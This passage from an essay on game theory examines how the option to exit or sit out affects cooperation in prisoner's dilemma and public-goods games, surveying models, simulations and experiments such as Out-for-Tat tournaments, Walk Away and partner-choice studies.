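The stronger claim depends on what a tournament score measures, which is the average payoff of a player who is equally likely to meet each of the entrants. The winning program is therefore the rational choice, among those entered, for somebody who expects to meet partners in those proportions. Somebody with other expectations may rationally choose differently. Kirchgässner makes the same point about Tit for Tat, using a 1982 result by David Kreps and colleagues. Tit for Tat is the best program if enough of the possible partners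 cooperate and the player knows this, but defection is best if too few do. He adds that if enough players wrongly believe there are many cooperators, they will cooperate out of self-interest and make the belief true, although he does not think a society should rely on its members being misinformed.

### An exit payoff by assumption

The exit payoff raises a separate difficulty, because the modeller chooses it. In the example above, changing it moves the moral program from behind Tit for Tat to ahead of it. A sceptic could say that Vanberg and Congleton made morality succeed by adding an exit option with a generous payoff.

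This seems too harsh, since the ordinary repeated game also rests on a stipulation, that players cannot leave. That is the stranger assumption for most dealings between adults, who change suppliers, resign and stop returning calls. Vanberg and Congleton could draw on a literature about this, including Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a study of how customers and members respond when a firm or an organisation gets worse. The outside payoff should still fit the case. A villager who depends on one moneylender has an outside payoff close to nothing, so the moral program has little to offer.

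Mor and Rosenschein proved a related result for a version in which a player who opts out gets a new partner but receives less in that round than mutual defection would give. If all players are fully rational and know how long the game lasts, the only equilibrium is defection in every round, just as it is without the exit. Every available partner is equally rational and will behave the same way, so changing partners lowers a player's payoff and brings no benefit. An exit is worth having only if a better partner may be available or if being alone is better than being cheated.

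### Moral or merely prudent

Kirchgässner objects that if the moral program does benefit the player who uses it, it is no longer moral in any interesting sense. In ordinary speech, he says, people act morally when they do something good for its own sake and not as a means to some further end. He equates "moral" with "altruistic", and an altruistic act leaves the person who does it worse off and benefits someone else. Two players who cooperate in a repeated game both gain noticeably, so he sees no particular moral quality in their behaviour. He quotes the economist Robert Frank, who calls such conduct prudent and not truly altruistic.

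On that definition Vanberg and Congleton's project could never succeed, because showing that a program benefits whoever uses it would also show that it isn't moral. Their first assumption is meant to avoid this. If morality belongs to a disposition, why the disposition is good to have is a separate question from why someone who has it acts as they do on a given day. Parents may raise a child to be honest because honest people tend to do well in life, and the child, once grown, may still return a lost wallet simply because it belongs to someone else.

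Kirchgässner comes close to granting this elsewhere in the same paper. He mentions experiments in which many people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma played only once, and cites Vanberg and Congleton for the view that this can count as moral behaviour. A person with an honest disposition acts on it there even to their own disadvantage, which meets even Kirchgässner's test for moral behaviour.

The simulation does not distinguish a calculating player, who exits because exit pays, from a principled one, who would never cheat anyone. Both run the same program and get the same score. They differ only in what they would do if the payoffs changed, for instance if they learned that the next round was the last. A merely prudent player would then rewrite the program to defect. Vanberg and Congleton's program would cooperate in that round, which supports their name for it.

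Some moral duties also lie beyond any argument of this form. Kirchgässner's examples are the duties of voters and judges. One person's vote almost never changes the result, and a judge who decides carelessly within the law may suffer nothing for it, yet a democracy needs most voters and judges to take some trouble. Nobody can punish them by leaving the game. Kirchgässner also cites Peter Koller, who in 1994 described a lopsided game with three moves for each side in which the weaker player is systematically exploited even though both pursue their long-run interest. Koller concluded that any attempt to base morality on each person's considered interest must fail. Kirchgässner says only that nobody had yet succeeded using game theory. The later *Morals From Rationality Alone?* calls it well known that social contract theories struggle to find principles that are both morally appealing and the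 only ones that prudence allows.

The cases of the voter and the judge show that Vanberg and Congleton's argument covers only part of morality, roughly the part about not cheating the people one deals with. That part is still large, and it is where temptation is strongest.

A more recent approach puts the moral motive into the model. Alger and Weibull (2012) asked which preferences survive when evolution rewards material success and nobody can see anyone else's preferences. The survivors are partly selfish and partly moral. Such a person gives weight 1 − κ to their own payoff and weight κ to the payoff they would get if everyone did as they do. In one round of the donation game, cooperating lowers the first term by c and raises the second from 0 to b − c, so the person cooperates if

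(1 − κ)(−c) + κ(b − c) > 0, which simplifies to κ > c/b.

The stable value of κ equals the degree of assortment, which is how much likelier people of one type are to meet that type than other people are. If b is three times c, assortment above one third is enough for people to cooperate with a stranger in a single round, even though cooperating lowers their own payoff and they expect nothing in return. The motive evolved because it benefited those who had it, but they don't act on it out of self-interest.

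## Sitting out for a fixed payoff

The moral program ends the match after one defection, whereas a player who sits out gives up only a single round. The prisoner's dilemma with this third move is known as the optional prisoner's dilemma. With the usual numbers and an outside payoff of 2, a player's payoffs are:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects | Partner sits out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 | 2 |
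| Defect | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Sit out | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Defecting is still the best reply to a cooperator, but against a defector a player earns 2 by sitting out and only 1 by defecting. Mutual defection is therefore no longer a Nash equilibrium. If both players sit out, neither gains or loses by changing its move alone.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that a rational player should engage only if it expects its partner to cooperate. Suppose a partner who plays will cooperate with probability q. Defecting earns 5q + (1 − q) on average, which beats the 2 points for sitting out if q is above 1/4. Cooperating earns 3q on average, which beats sitting out only if q is above 2/3. Defecting earns more than cooperating whatever q is, so even a player with good reason to engage has no reason to cooperate. Two self-interested players who both work this out will sit out and get 2 points each,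 which is more than the 1 point from mutual defection but less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation.

### Judging others by oneself

John Orbell, a political scientist, and Robyn Dawes, a psychologist, thought real people might do better than this. People often guess how others will behave from how they would behave themselves. Someone inclined to cooperate will then expect cooperation and be keen to play, while someone inclined to defect will expect defection and stay out. In 1991 they showed that cooperators can earn more than defectors on average if this difference in expectations is large enough and cooperation is common enough.

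Suppose half the population are cooperators, who agree to play 90 percent of the time, and half are defectors, who agree only 10 percent of the time. With the payoffs above, a cooperator who agrees to play has a 45 percent chance of meeting a willing cooperator, for a gain of 1 point over the outside payoff, and a 5 percent chance of meeting a willing defector, for a loss of 2. Its average gain is 0.35, or 0.315 counting the rounds it declines. A defector who agrees to play gains 1.3 on average, but it agrees so rarely that its overall gain is only 0.13. With this even split, cooperators do better than defectors if they agree to play at least 4.8 times as often. If three quarters of the population are cooperators, 3.6 times as often is enough.

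The cooperators' advantage in this example depends on defectors underestimating how many of the willing players are cooperators. A defector who noticed the true number would play every round and gain 1.3 points each time. People may correct such a mistake with experience, and the advantage would then disappear.

Orbell and Dawes tested the idea in 1993 by comparing people who could decline to play with people who had to play the same game. The payoff for sitting out was zero, so a player could gain by playing only if the other side cooperated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people earned more on average when they could decline. The option helped intending cooperators, those who would cooperate if they had to play, and generally hurt intending defectors. Under some conditions, intending cooperators earned more than intending defectors. Orbell and Dawes had to rely on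 statistical arguments for these claims because a person who sits out does not reveal what they would have done. They also concluded that the participants who chose to play were not good at spotting trustworthy partners and were relying on their own tendency to cooperate.

### The cycle among players without memory

In the simplest evolutionary version, each player always makes the same move and players are paired at random. Let x be the share of cooperators and y the share of defectors, with everyone else sitting out. On average, a cooperator earns x − 2y more than the outside payoff of 2, and a defector earns 3x − y more.

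These two expressions produce a cycle like rock, paper, scissors. When nearly everyone cooperates, defectors earn the most and spread. Once there are more than three defectors for each cooperator, players who sit out earn more than both other groups and take over. When almost everyone sits out, two cooperators who meet earn 3 each while those sitting out earn 2, so cooperation spreads again, and then defection does too.

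Defectors always earn more than cooperators, by 2x + y in this example, so the ratio of defectors to cooperators keeps rising. The last step therefore depends partly on chance, because cooperation can return only if at least two new cooperators appear when defectors are absent or very rare. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games with optional participation*, Szabó and Hauert found that randomly paired players always end up sitting out, whatever mixture they start from.

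Larger groups can restart the cycle without luck. Hauert, De Monte and colleagues (2002), in *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games*, studied a game in which each member of a group contributes either 1 point or nothing to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by a number r and divided equally among everyone who plays. In a group of five with r at 3, each point contributed returns only 3/5 of a point to the contributor, so a player does better by contributing nothing. If three of the five sit out, each point returns 3/2 to the contributor, and a player does better by contributing. Sitting out makes groups small enough for cooperation to recover. This cannot happen in pairs, because a pair faces a dilemma only if r is below 2, and if one of the two sits out, the other has no one to play with.

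Even in a small group, a defector earns 1 point more than each cooperator. Cooperators can still earn more on average across groups, because more of them are in groups where many people contribute. Hauert and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of ten and r = 5. The first has eight cooperators, who earn 3 each, and two defectors, who earn 4 each. The second has two cooperators, who earn nothing, and eight defectors, who earn 1 each. Over both groups, cooperators average 2.4 and defectors 1.6.

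When r is 2 or less, Hauert and colleagues found only brief bursts of cooperation between long periods in which nearly everyone sat out. Above 2, the shares of the three types kept rising and falling. The population avoided mutual defection, but averaged over time, each type earned exactly the outside payoff, the same as if everyone had always sat out.

People given this choice also split into the three types. *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games* (2014) reviews an experiment in which defectors were the most common type when the outside payoff was 0.5 and r was 3. At an outside payoff of 1.5, most people sat out, and at 2.5 even more did. Raising r to 6 while keeping the outside payoff at 2.5 moved people towards cooperation.

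### Remembering who defected

A player with a memory can sit out selectively. John Batali and Philip Kitcher studied the strategy Discriminating Altruist, which cooperates with anyone who has never defected on it and refuses to play with anyone who has. It resembles Out-for-Tat, but it may be paired again with a defector it has refused. Each defector can exploit it only once, so defectors no longer gain on cooperators at every step as they do in the memoryless game.

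Batali and Kitcher compared three versions of the game. In the compulsory version, players must play whomever they meet. In the semi-optional version, either player can refuse, and both then take the outside payoff. In the fully optional version, players first signal whether they are willing, and only willing players are paired. The distinction matters because a player who turns down a partner in the semi-optional game has to wait until the next pairing. By contrast, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who walks away from a dishonest car dealer can start bargaining with the dealer next door at once.

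With five simple strategies, Batali and Kitcher found the same cycle as before, with Discriminating Altruists as the cooperators. Defectors gave way to players who never engage, who gave way to Discriminating Altruists, and defectors eventually returned. Defectors most likely return through the drift described earlier, in which players who cooperate with everyone become common by chance and defectors then exploit them. Batali and Kitcher concluded that populations would still spend most of their time in states of high cooperation, and more so in the fully optional game than in the semi-optional one. In the compulsory game, populations can be stuck at low cooperation for many generations.

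Their simulations allowed any strategy based on a partner's last two moves. Both optional games again produced much more cooperation than the compulsory one, but the fully optional game produced slightly less than the semi-optional game, the opposite of what the analysis had predicted. The simulations could not include Discriminating Altruist, which has to remember a defection for longer than two rounds. They therefore support the general claim that refusing helps cooperation, but provide little evidence about whether Discriminating Altruist is the reason.

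In *Games Social Animals Play* (1999), Kitcher called his own earlier analysis of opting out too simple. He argued that a social primate's access to food and protection depends on which others will take its side. Others watch how it behaves, so its conduct in one encounter can change what it gets from many later ones. A weak animal may do best by accepting poor terms, because others will then choose it as a partner more often. The payoff for sitting out therefore differs between animals, and those with the most reason to refuse a bad deal may be the least able to do so.

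### How good the alternative should be

Khodarinova and Webb, in *Putting the Prisoner's Dilemma in Context*, worked out how the outside payoff affects cooperation when players can remember. Players in their model leave for good, as in the earlier ten-round matches, instead of sitting out single rounds. Even so, the model shows most clearly why the outside payoff should be neither too low nor too high. They used the usual payoffs and three strategies: Out-for-Tat, Always Defect and a loner who never plays.

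If O is above 3, everyone ends up alone, because even steady cooperation yields a lower payoff. If O is below 1, leaving a defector is worse than staying and defecting, and long matches can lead to either defection or cooperation, as in the ordinary repeated game.

Between these values, the option to leave can let cooperators become established among defectors. An Out-for-Tat player among constant defectors loses the first round and then collects O, while the defectors collect 1 point in every round, so the Out-for-Tat player does better if δO > 1. To deter defection among Out-for-Tat players, O must also be below 5 − 2/δ. When δ is 0.9, O must therefore lie between about 1.1 and 2.8, and within that range a population that starts with some of each type ends up cooperating.

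If O is somewhat too high for the length of the match, cooperation survives alongside defection. With δ at 0.75 and O at 2.5, a mixture of 87.5 percent Out-for-Tat and 12.5 percent Always Defect is stable. In 77 percent of matches, two Out-for-Tat players meet and cooperate throughout. In another 22 percent, an Out-for-Tat player meets a defector, and both end up taking the fixed payoff. Khodarinova and Webb found no cycles in this model. Adding unconditional cooperators did not upset the mixture. In the cooperative region, the population ended as a blend of unconditional cooperators and Out-for-Tat players.

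The result depends on the questionable assumption that defectors stay with each other when they could earn more by leaving. If they leave, with O = 2 and δ = 0.9, Out-for-Tat can no longer spread from a tiny share of a population of defectors, as the ten-round example showed. Loners, who earn 20 points a match, can displace the defectors, who earn 19 from each other. But cooperation then takes hold only if Out-for-Tat players make up more than one in eight of those still willing to play, so loners do not remove the earlier threshold.

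### Sitting out as a punishment

In the models so far, sitting out protects a player who has met a defector. It can also punish the defector, if both players would otherwise go back to cooperating. Suppose two players using Pavlov, the win-stay, lose-shift strategy, have been cooperating and one defects. Both defect in the next round and then both cooperate again. With the usual payoffs, the defector gains 2 points in the first round (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in the second (1 instead of 3), so the punishment only just cancels the gain. If the pair also sat out a round, with O at 2, the defector would lose another point and end up worse off than by cooperating.

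Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, found that evolution tends to favour strategies of this kind. They simulated groups of three playing the common-pot game repeatedly, with occasional mistakes. In each round, players could cooperate, defect or sit out, depending on how many players had done each in the round before, which gives 59,049 possible strategies. Players tried new strategies at random and copied those that did well. In a population that began by always defecting, cooperation rose to about 94 percent. Without repetition, it never rose above 40 percent even when players could sit out, and it was also low in repeated games without that option.

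Three small families of strategies, less than 1 percent of all those possible, made up the population more than 96 percent of the time. They cooperate as long as everyone else does, and they respond to a defection with one round of sitting out and one of mutual defection, in either order, before returning to cooperation. When Chen and colleagues removed these families from the simulation, cooperation fell to 71.5 percent, and when they also removed close variants, it fell to 40.2 percent. This is good evidence that the cooperation comes from these responses to defection rather than simply from having a third move.

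The outside payoff works differently here than it does for a player who leaves for good. Chen and colleagues found that a small payoff was enough for almost full cooperation because it made sitting out a harsher punishment, while a large one reduced cooperation because players preferred the safe income. When players who tried to sit out sometimes failed and had to repeat their last move, cooperation dropped sharply only if more than 90 percent of attempts failed. Cooperators do not need to find each other for this to work, as they do in models where players leave for new partners.

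### Neighbours and networks

Players may also meet the same few neighbours repeatedly. Szabó and Hauert placed players without memory on a square grid, where each plays its four neighbours and sometimes copies one who earns more. They set R at 1, P and S at 0 and O at 0.3, and varied T between 1 and 2. Cooperators, defectors and players who sat out could all survive, in patches that kept replacing one another. The average player earned more than the outside payoff, which never happens in the long run when players are paired at random. Cooperators in a cluster mostly meet each other, and players who sit out limit the spread of nearby defectors.

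The grid matters because it keeps local booms and busts separate. Szabó and Hauert also tried random networks in which every player still had four neighbours. Above a certain temptation to defect, the booms and busts happened across the whole population at once. At T = 1.8 in a population of a million, the swings grew until only one strategy was left. In 87 percent of runs everyone ended up sitting out, and in the other 13 percent everyone defected.

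Hauert and colleagues found a similar benefit in the common-pot game on a grid. With an outside payoff of 1, cooperators survived whenever r was above 2, but without the option of sitting out they needed an r of about 3.9. When r was low, however, the average player earned less than the outside payoff, so players as a group would have been better off without the game, even though there was more cooperation.

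A player who sits out in these models also gives its partner the outside payoff, which doesn't fit cases like a colleague abandoning a joint project. In *Exit rights open complex pathways to cooperation*, Shen, Jusup and colleagues (2020) studied "exiters", who take a small payoff for themselves and leave their partner with nothing. When players met at random and only once, everyone became an exiter, however small the exit payoff.

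Shen and colleagues then let cooperators play Tit for Tat over repeated rounds. Universal cooperation became stable when the chance of another round exceeded (T − 1)/T. In a single-round game, the same threshold applied to the chance of knowing a partner's reputation. If T is 1.5, for example, either chance must be above one in three. Defection was unstable for any exit payoff above zero, because exiters earn more than defectors who meet each other.

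Shen and colleagues set P and S both to zero, so a Tit for Tat player loses nothing by meeting a defector. With enough repetition, cooperators would therefore displace defectors even without an exit option. Adding the option creates another way for cooperation to fail, because a population of exiters is also stable, and cooperators can spread in it only if their share is larger than the exit payoff. The option is more useful when S is below P, as with the usual payoffs. A few Tit for Tat players among defectors then earn less than the defectors do, and exiters can help cooperators by displacing the defectors.

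On a grid, cooperators, defectors and exiters displaced one another in the usual cycle for most exit payoffs up to about half of R. In a narrow range of exit payoffs just below 0.52, exiters drove out the defectors while a few cooperators survived, and these cooperators then took over the grid. Above 0.52, exiters eliminated the cooperators too. A stronger temptation to defect (T) mostly led to more exiting, and when T was above about 1.9, defectors could die out and leave only cooperators.

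On random networks, by contrast, with T at 1.4 and an exit payoff between 0.30 and 0.35, the swings became so large that exiters died out and defectors won, although the payoffs should have favoured exiting. On networks where a few players have very many neighbours, the well-connected players mostly cooperated, while the others switched between defecting and exiting. Cooperation survived there even when T was 4. An exit option therefore helps cooperation among neighbours only on some networks and at some payoffs, and Shen and colleagues say that exit rights are no panacea.

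### Promising to cooperate and then sitting out

When people can sit out, they may do so instead of either cooperating or defecting. Shen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Tessa Haesevoets and others in which exit mostly replaced defection. Among the pairs who played, a larger share of people cooperated, but fewer people cooperated overall because many had chosen to exit.

Asking players to commit beforehand doesn't solve this problem. *Emergence of Cooperation and Commitment in Optional Prisoner's Dilemma* (Song and Han, 2025) models a single-round game in which players first decide whether to accept a joint commitment. It takes effect only if both accept, and each then pays a small cost to maintain it. Players then cooperate, defect or sit out, and their choice can depend on whether the commitment was formed. The payoffs are those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, and the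 payoff for sitting out is between 0 and 1.

Players accepted the commitment slightly more often when they could sit out than when they had to play, although acceptance was low to begin with. Once the commitment cost anything, cooperation was close to zero and most players sat out, with more doing so as the outside payoff rose. This makes sense, because the commitment left the game's payoffs unchanged and carried no penalty for breaking it. Being able to sit out also made it safer to accept the commitment without intending to keep it.

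Song and Han then had an institution reward players who kept the commitment. Under a strict rule, only committed players who cooperated got the reward. With an outside payoff of 0.1, a reward of about 0.75 turned a population of defectors into one that mostly cooperated. Under a flexible rule, committed players who sat out also got the reward, and some players accepted the commitment, sat out and collected it. The strict rule produced more cooperation, but when the outside payoff was high and the reward was 0.5 or less, the flexible rule gave the population a higher total payoff, because the strict rule discouraged players from sitting out when that was nearly as good as cooperating.

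## Simulations in which players leave and meet strangers

A builder who cheats a customer in a small village may soon have no customers, but in a city the same builder can lose that customer and quickly find another who hasn't heard about it.

Researchers have simulated the city by sending everyone who loses a partner straight back to the partner pool. In most of these simulations, Out-for-Tat did better than exploiters, even though exploiters can earn 5 points in every round as long as they keep finding new cooperators. It did not do better in short games, and the reasons for its success would not always apply to a real market.

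### Contests without memory or reputation

The players in Schuessler's 1989 contest were anonymous and could leave after every game. He had removed nearly everything that theorists thought cooperation depends on, but cooperation between self-interested players could still emerge. He concluded that cooperation is much more robust than most game theorists and sociologists had realised, and he thought the model could be used to study the social stability of free markets.

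In *Exit, Anonymity and the Chances of Egoistical Cooperation*, the EdK-Group tested a wider field of fifteen strategies. Some stayed with a defector and tried to get it to cooperate, and others left quickly. Some seemingly clever strategies tried to profit from the way the search for partners develops. For example, a player might exploit strangers while many cooperators are still searching, then settle down with one before none are left. Opportunism often did fairly well, according to Axelrod's review, but Out-for-Tat was the most successful strategy, both here and in most of the smaller fields that the group tested. A good deal of cooperation survived.

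Axelrod had doubts about the method, partly because the group had picked the fifteen strategies itself. He recommended starting from a large range of possible strategies and letting new ones arise by mutation. He also complained that simulations differ in so many details that it is hard to tell which one caused a difference in results, and he advised researchers to reproduce an earlier study before adding to it.

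### Eight strategies and one pool

Joyce, Kennison and colleagues (2006), in *My Way or the Highway*, kept as much of Axelrod's evolutionary tournament as they could and added the option of leaving. They suspected that Tit for Tat owed much of its fame to a tournament that players could not leave, whereas animals tend to leave unpleasant situations. They wrote the program twice, on different software, and both versions gave the same results.

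Their name for Out-for-Tat was MOTH, short for "My-way Or The Highway". It competed with seven other strategies:

| Strategy | Moves | Leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Out-for-Tat (MOTH) | Always cooperates | When the partner defects |
| Tit for Tat | Copies the partner's last move | Never |
| Always Cooperate | Always cooperates | Never |
| Always Defect | Always defects | Never |
| Defect-and-leave (Hit and Run) | Always defects | After every game |
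| Santa | Always cooperates | After every game |
| Nasty Moth | Always defects | When the partner defects |
| Nasty Hit and Run | Always defects | After one game if the partner defected, otherwise after two |

Each simulation consisted of 40 matches, and each match had a fixed number of games, from 2 to 320. At the start, the program paired the players at random. After every game either partner could end the partnership, and the program then gave each of them a random partner from the pool for the next game, so there was no penalty for leaving. The payoffs were the usual 3, 0, 5 and 1, and a version with donation-game payoffs gave almost the same results. After each match, the number of players using each strategy changed in proportion to the strategy's total score, which is the replicator dynamic that Axelrod preferred. Each strategy started with ten players, and Joyce and colleagues generally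 ran 20 simulations for each setting.

The number of games per match mattered most. In very short matches, strategies that defected in the first game did well, and defect-and-leave and Nasty Moth beat Always Defect. In matches of more than ten games, strategies that cooperated in the first game did well, especially Out-for-Tat. The advantage shifted from defecting first to cooperating first when matches were between four and ten games long.

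A simplified version of the tournament gives a similar figure. Suppose half of a large population uses Out-for-Tat and half uses defect-and-leave. In the first game a defector has an even chance of meeting a cooperator, so it earns 3 points on average. Its chance falls to one in three in the second game and one in four in the third, because cooperators who find each other stop looking. By the tenth game it earns less than 1.4 points on average. An Out-for-Tat player earns nothing from each defector it meets, but it needs to find another cooperator only once. Their average totals for a match are:

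| Games per match | Out-for-Tat | Defect-and-leave |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 10.7 | 10.8 |
| 6 | 13.2 | 12.4 |
| 10 | 23.9 | 18.1 |
| 20 | 52.1 | 30.6 |

Out-for-Tat overtakes at six games. If only a quarter of the population uses it, it overtakes at eight.

None of the eight strategies defects against its first partner, leaves, and then plays Out-for-Tat. In the half-and-half population, such a strategy would average 20.9 points over ten games, less than Out-for-Tat. But if almost everyone else used Out-for-Tat, it would earn 5 points once and 3 points in each of the other nine games, for a total of 32, while the others earn 30. Out-for-Tat is therefore not an equilibrium when switching partners carries no penalty, and its success in this tournament depends partly on the absence of such a strategy.

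### Out-for-Tat against Tit for Tat

Joyce and colleagues also ran Out-for-Tat against only the three strategies that never leave. It became the most common strategy at four games per match and had a majority in longer matches, and it was consistently ahead of Tit for Tat. This is probably because Tit for Tat stays with a constant defector and earns 1 point a game for the rest of the match, while Out-for-Tat leaves and may earn 3 points with someone else in the next game.

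Out-for-Tat did slightly better than Tit for Tat when each played in a separate simulation against only Always Cooperate and Always Defect. Out-for-Tat reached a majority at four games per match, while Tit for Tat needed at least five. In longer matches, Out-for-Tat averaged about 90 percent of the players and Tit for Tat about 85 percent.

Tit for Tat did better in one respect. Together with Always Cooperate, it eliminated Always Defect in every match longer than 20 games, while Out-for-Tat and Always Cooperate never quite did so, even in the longest matches. The matching rule probably explains this. If a single constant defector remains among Out-for-Tat players, its partner leaves after the first game, but everyone else is by then in a cooperating pair, so these two are the only players in the pool and the program pairs them again. The defector earns 5 points every game from the same player,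 who keeps leaving but cannot refuse to be paired with it again. Defectors then become more common. Once there are two, they soon meet, and since neither ever leaves, they earn 1 point a game and their numbers fall again. Tit for Tat players would have held a lone defector to 1 point a game from the second game on.

Joyce and colleagues then tested whether 5, 10 or 20 players each of Out-for-Tat and Tit for Tat could invade a population of 300, made up of 50 players of each of the other six strategies. With five games per match, no strategy that cooperated first ended with more than one or two players. With 10 or 20 games, the strategies that cooperated first nearly eliminated those that defected first, and Out-for-Tat outnumbered Tit for Tat by about ten to one. Even Always Cooperate finished ahead of Tit for Tat. The number of newcomers made little difference. However, this population was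 fairly easy to invade because a third of the residents were Always Cooperate and Santa players. A few Out-for-Tat players among nothing but defectors would have had far more trouble finding a cooperator.

Joyce and colleagues liked Out-for-Tat mainly because it requires so little of an animal. In a tournament, a Tit for Tat player has to remember only the last move, because its partner is always there. In the wild, a cheat may be gone for months, so an animal playing Tit for Tat would have to recognise it and remember what it did. An animal playing Out-for-Tat only has to stay where things go well. Their example is the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off larger fish, its clients. Client and cleaner don't need to know each other as individuals if both turn up at the same place. Another species mimics the cleaner and bites clients instead, and it gets away with this because it only has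 to look like any cleaner. The example counts both for and against the simple rule, since a client that cannot tell cleaners apart can leave a cheat and come back to it the next day.

### Walking away in space

In these tournaments the program finds each player's next partner. *Principles of cooperation across systems* (Aktipis, 2015) describes a simulation Aktipis published in 2004 in which players had to move around to find partners. Two players who met played a prisoner's dilemma and stayed together until one left or something else broke up the pair. Her Walk Away players always cooperated, and they moved to another place if their partner defected. They could not identify defectors before playing them or remember them afterwards.

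Walk Away outperformed every other strategy in the simulation, including Tit for Tat. Aktipis explains in *How to Walk Away* that it also needed fewer initial cooperators than Tit for Tat to invade a population of defectors. Defectors spent more of their time alone because pairs containing a defector broke up, while pairs of cooperators stayed together.

Moving through space differs from being rematched automatically in a pool only in the time it takes to find a new partner. A wandering defector whose victims leave at once has to find a new one in more than three rounds out of five to earn more than a settled cooperator. In a thinly populated space it will find new victims far less often than that, and Aktipis found that defectors did better than cooperators only when finding a new partner was easy.

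The biologists Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar also found, in a 1993 mathematical model, that defectors benefit when new partners are easy to find, but they concluded that mobility restricts cooperation. Aktipis thinks their disagreement with her comes partly from how pairs end. Enquist and Leimar's pairs separated when one player left or when they reached a maximum time together, so even two contented cooperators eventually had to search again. In her model they could stay together. This seems right as a partial explanation, because a time limit reduces what a cooperator gains from finding a good partner and keeps sending cooperators back to the search, where defectors can exploit them.

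Cooperators also suffer when new partners are hard to find, because leaving after an accidental defection is then worse than forgiving it. Walk Away may therefore do poorly in sparse populations where mistakes are frequent, even though defectors do badly there too.

### Remembering partners

A defector in a limited population will eventually meet some of the same people again. In *Preferential Partner Selection in an Evolutionary Study of Prisoner's Dilemma*, Ashlock, Smucker and colleagues studied a population of thirty players who remember everyone they have dealt with, choose whom to approach and can refuse offers. They extended a model from *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Choice and Refusal of Partners*, in which Stanley, Ashlock and Tesfatsion had found that cooperation emerged faster when players could choose and refuse partners than when everyone had to play everyone else.

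Each player keeps an estimate of what a game with each other player is worth. All estimates start at 3, the payoff for mutual cooperation. After any dealing with a partner, the player updates its estimate of that partner:

new estimate = ω × old estimate + (1 − ω) × latest payoff

The memory weight ω is 0.7 in the standard setting, so the latest payoff counts for 30 percent of the updated estimate. In each of 150 rounds, every player makes an offer to the player for whom it has the highest estimate, choosing at random if there is a tie. It refuses offers from players whose estimates are below a tolerance level of 1.6 and has to accept all others. A player whose offer is refused gets 1 point. A player who finds nobody tolerable neither makes nor accepts offers and gets 1.6 points as a "wallflower".

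A cooperator therefore refuses to play a defector after two defections, as its estimate of the defector falls from 3 to 2.1 and then to 1.47. Two constant defectors play each other four times before refusing, as their estimates fall from 3 to 2.4, 1.98, 1.69 and 1.48. If ω is 0.4, the latest payoff counts for more, so a cooperator refuses after one defection and two defectors refuse after two games.

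A careful exploiter can stay within these limits. With ω at 0.7, a partner who defects in every other game reaches the point of refusal at the fifth game. One who defects only in every third game never does, because the cooperator's estimate recovers between defections and stays just above 1.6. The exploiter then averages 3.67 points a game and the cooperator 2. Stanley and colleagues saw this in their simulations, where predatory players formed long relationships with victims and defected only as often as the victims would tolerate. Choice helps the exploiter, since it can seek out the best victim, and refusal stops only the most frequent defectors.

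Each strategy in Ashlock and colleagues' simulations was a small program with 16 internal states, generated at random rather than written by the researchers. The program's state could depend on its whole history with a partner. After each 150-round tournament, offspring of the twenty highest-scoring players replaced the other ten, with occasional mutations. This comes much closer to the method Axelrod had recommended. The starting population was unpromising for cooperation, because on average only one or two of the thirty programs would cooperate from beginning to end with a copy of themselves.

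When players had to take partners at random and could not refuse, many of the 40 populations never reached full cooperation. When players could choose and refuse partners, nearly all populations ended up either with everyone cooperating throughout or with each pair defecting once on average and cooperating from then on. The second outcome gave an average payoff of about 2.69. Average payoffs were higher than under random matching over a wide range of tolerance levels, memory weights and starting estimates.

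The population's average payoff sometimes jumped above 3, even though no pair can average more than 3 points per player per game. Ashlock and colleagues traced the jumps to a mixture of two types of player. Bobs defected at first and then settled down, while Raquels cooperated so readily that everyone wanted to play with them. A player's score was its average payoff per game, however many games it played, so a Bob with a few very profitable games raised the population's average more than a Raquel with many ordinary games reduced it. This scoring also meant that being chosen often did not in itself raise a cooperator's score. It would have been worth more if players had competed on total points, so these simulations may understate how much partner choice rewards cooperators.

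Refusal can also end nearly all play. If a refused player got 2.75 points instead of 1, being turned down was better than mutual defection, and nearly all populations became wallflowers. In some runs, the players defected on each other four times and then stopped playing. Whenever a more cooperative player appeared, the others exploited it and collected refusal payoffs, and it soon died out. Some populations also became wallflowers when the memory weight was low, so that players would not forgive even one defection, or when wallflowers earned almost as much as cooperating partners. At low memory weights, Ashlock and colleagues found wallflower populations only if few players were likely to be cooperative at the start.

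They then let the tolerance level or the memory weight evolve along with the strategies. Populations typically became intolerant of anyone who had defected even once against a cooperator, which is close to Out-for-Tat with a memory. Their average payoffs were lower than those of populations with fixed settings, but higher than under random matching. Being strict apparently benefited individual players, even though the population as a whole would have done better with some patience.

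The players in Esther Hauk's *Leaving the Prison* are also small programs. They agree to a game only if they expect more from it than an acceptable minimum, which rises or falls with their experience. The population divides into groups according to how exploitative its members are. Cooperators do better than defectors as soon as there are at least two of them, a much lower requirement than a share of the whole population. This makes sense when players remember, because two cooperators who have found each other can keep playing together and refuse the rest, however many defectors there are.

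All of this depends on defectors running out of people to cheat. Ashlock and colleagues cite a 1991 result by the biologist Lee Dugatkin, in which a large population is divided into isolated patches and defectors can exploit one patch and move to the next before anyone ostracises them. As with Tullock's merchants, remembering one's own dealings helps less as the population grows.

### When a partner is easy to replace

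Players in these simulations need nothing from each other except the next move. *Partner choice increases observed reciprocity-based cooperation but decreases unobserved stake-based cooperation* (Barclay, 2025) considers the stake that someone with a good partner has in that partner's welfare, since a partner who dies, falls ill or goes bankrupt can no longer cooperate. This stake can make it worthwhile to help even if the partner never finds out, but there is less reason to help when another partner is easy to find.

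Barclay's model is mathematical. Two players cooperate in a donation game with continuation probability δ, so the partnership is worth (b − c)/(1 − δ) to each of them. In one round, a player can pay a cost a to raise the partner's chance of remaining available from δ to δ + h. If the partner is lost anyway, the player can replace it with an equally cooperative third person with probability f. If nobody sees the help, it is worth giving when

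h(1 − f)(b − c)/(1 − δ) > a.

The left side gets smaller as f rises, and when a replacement is certain there is no reason to help at all.

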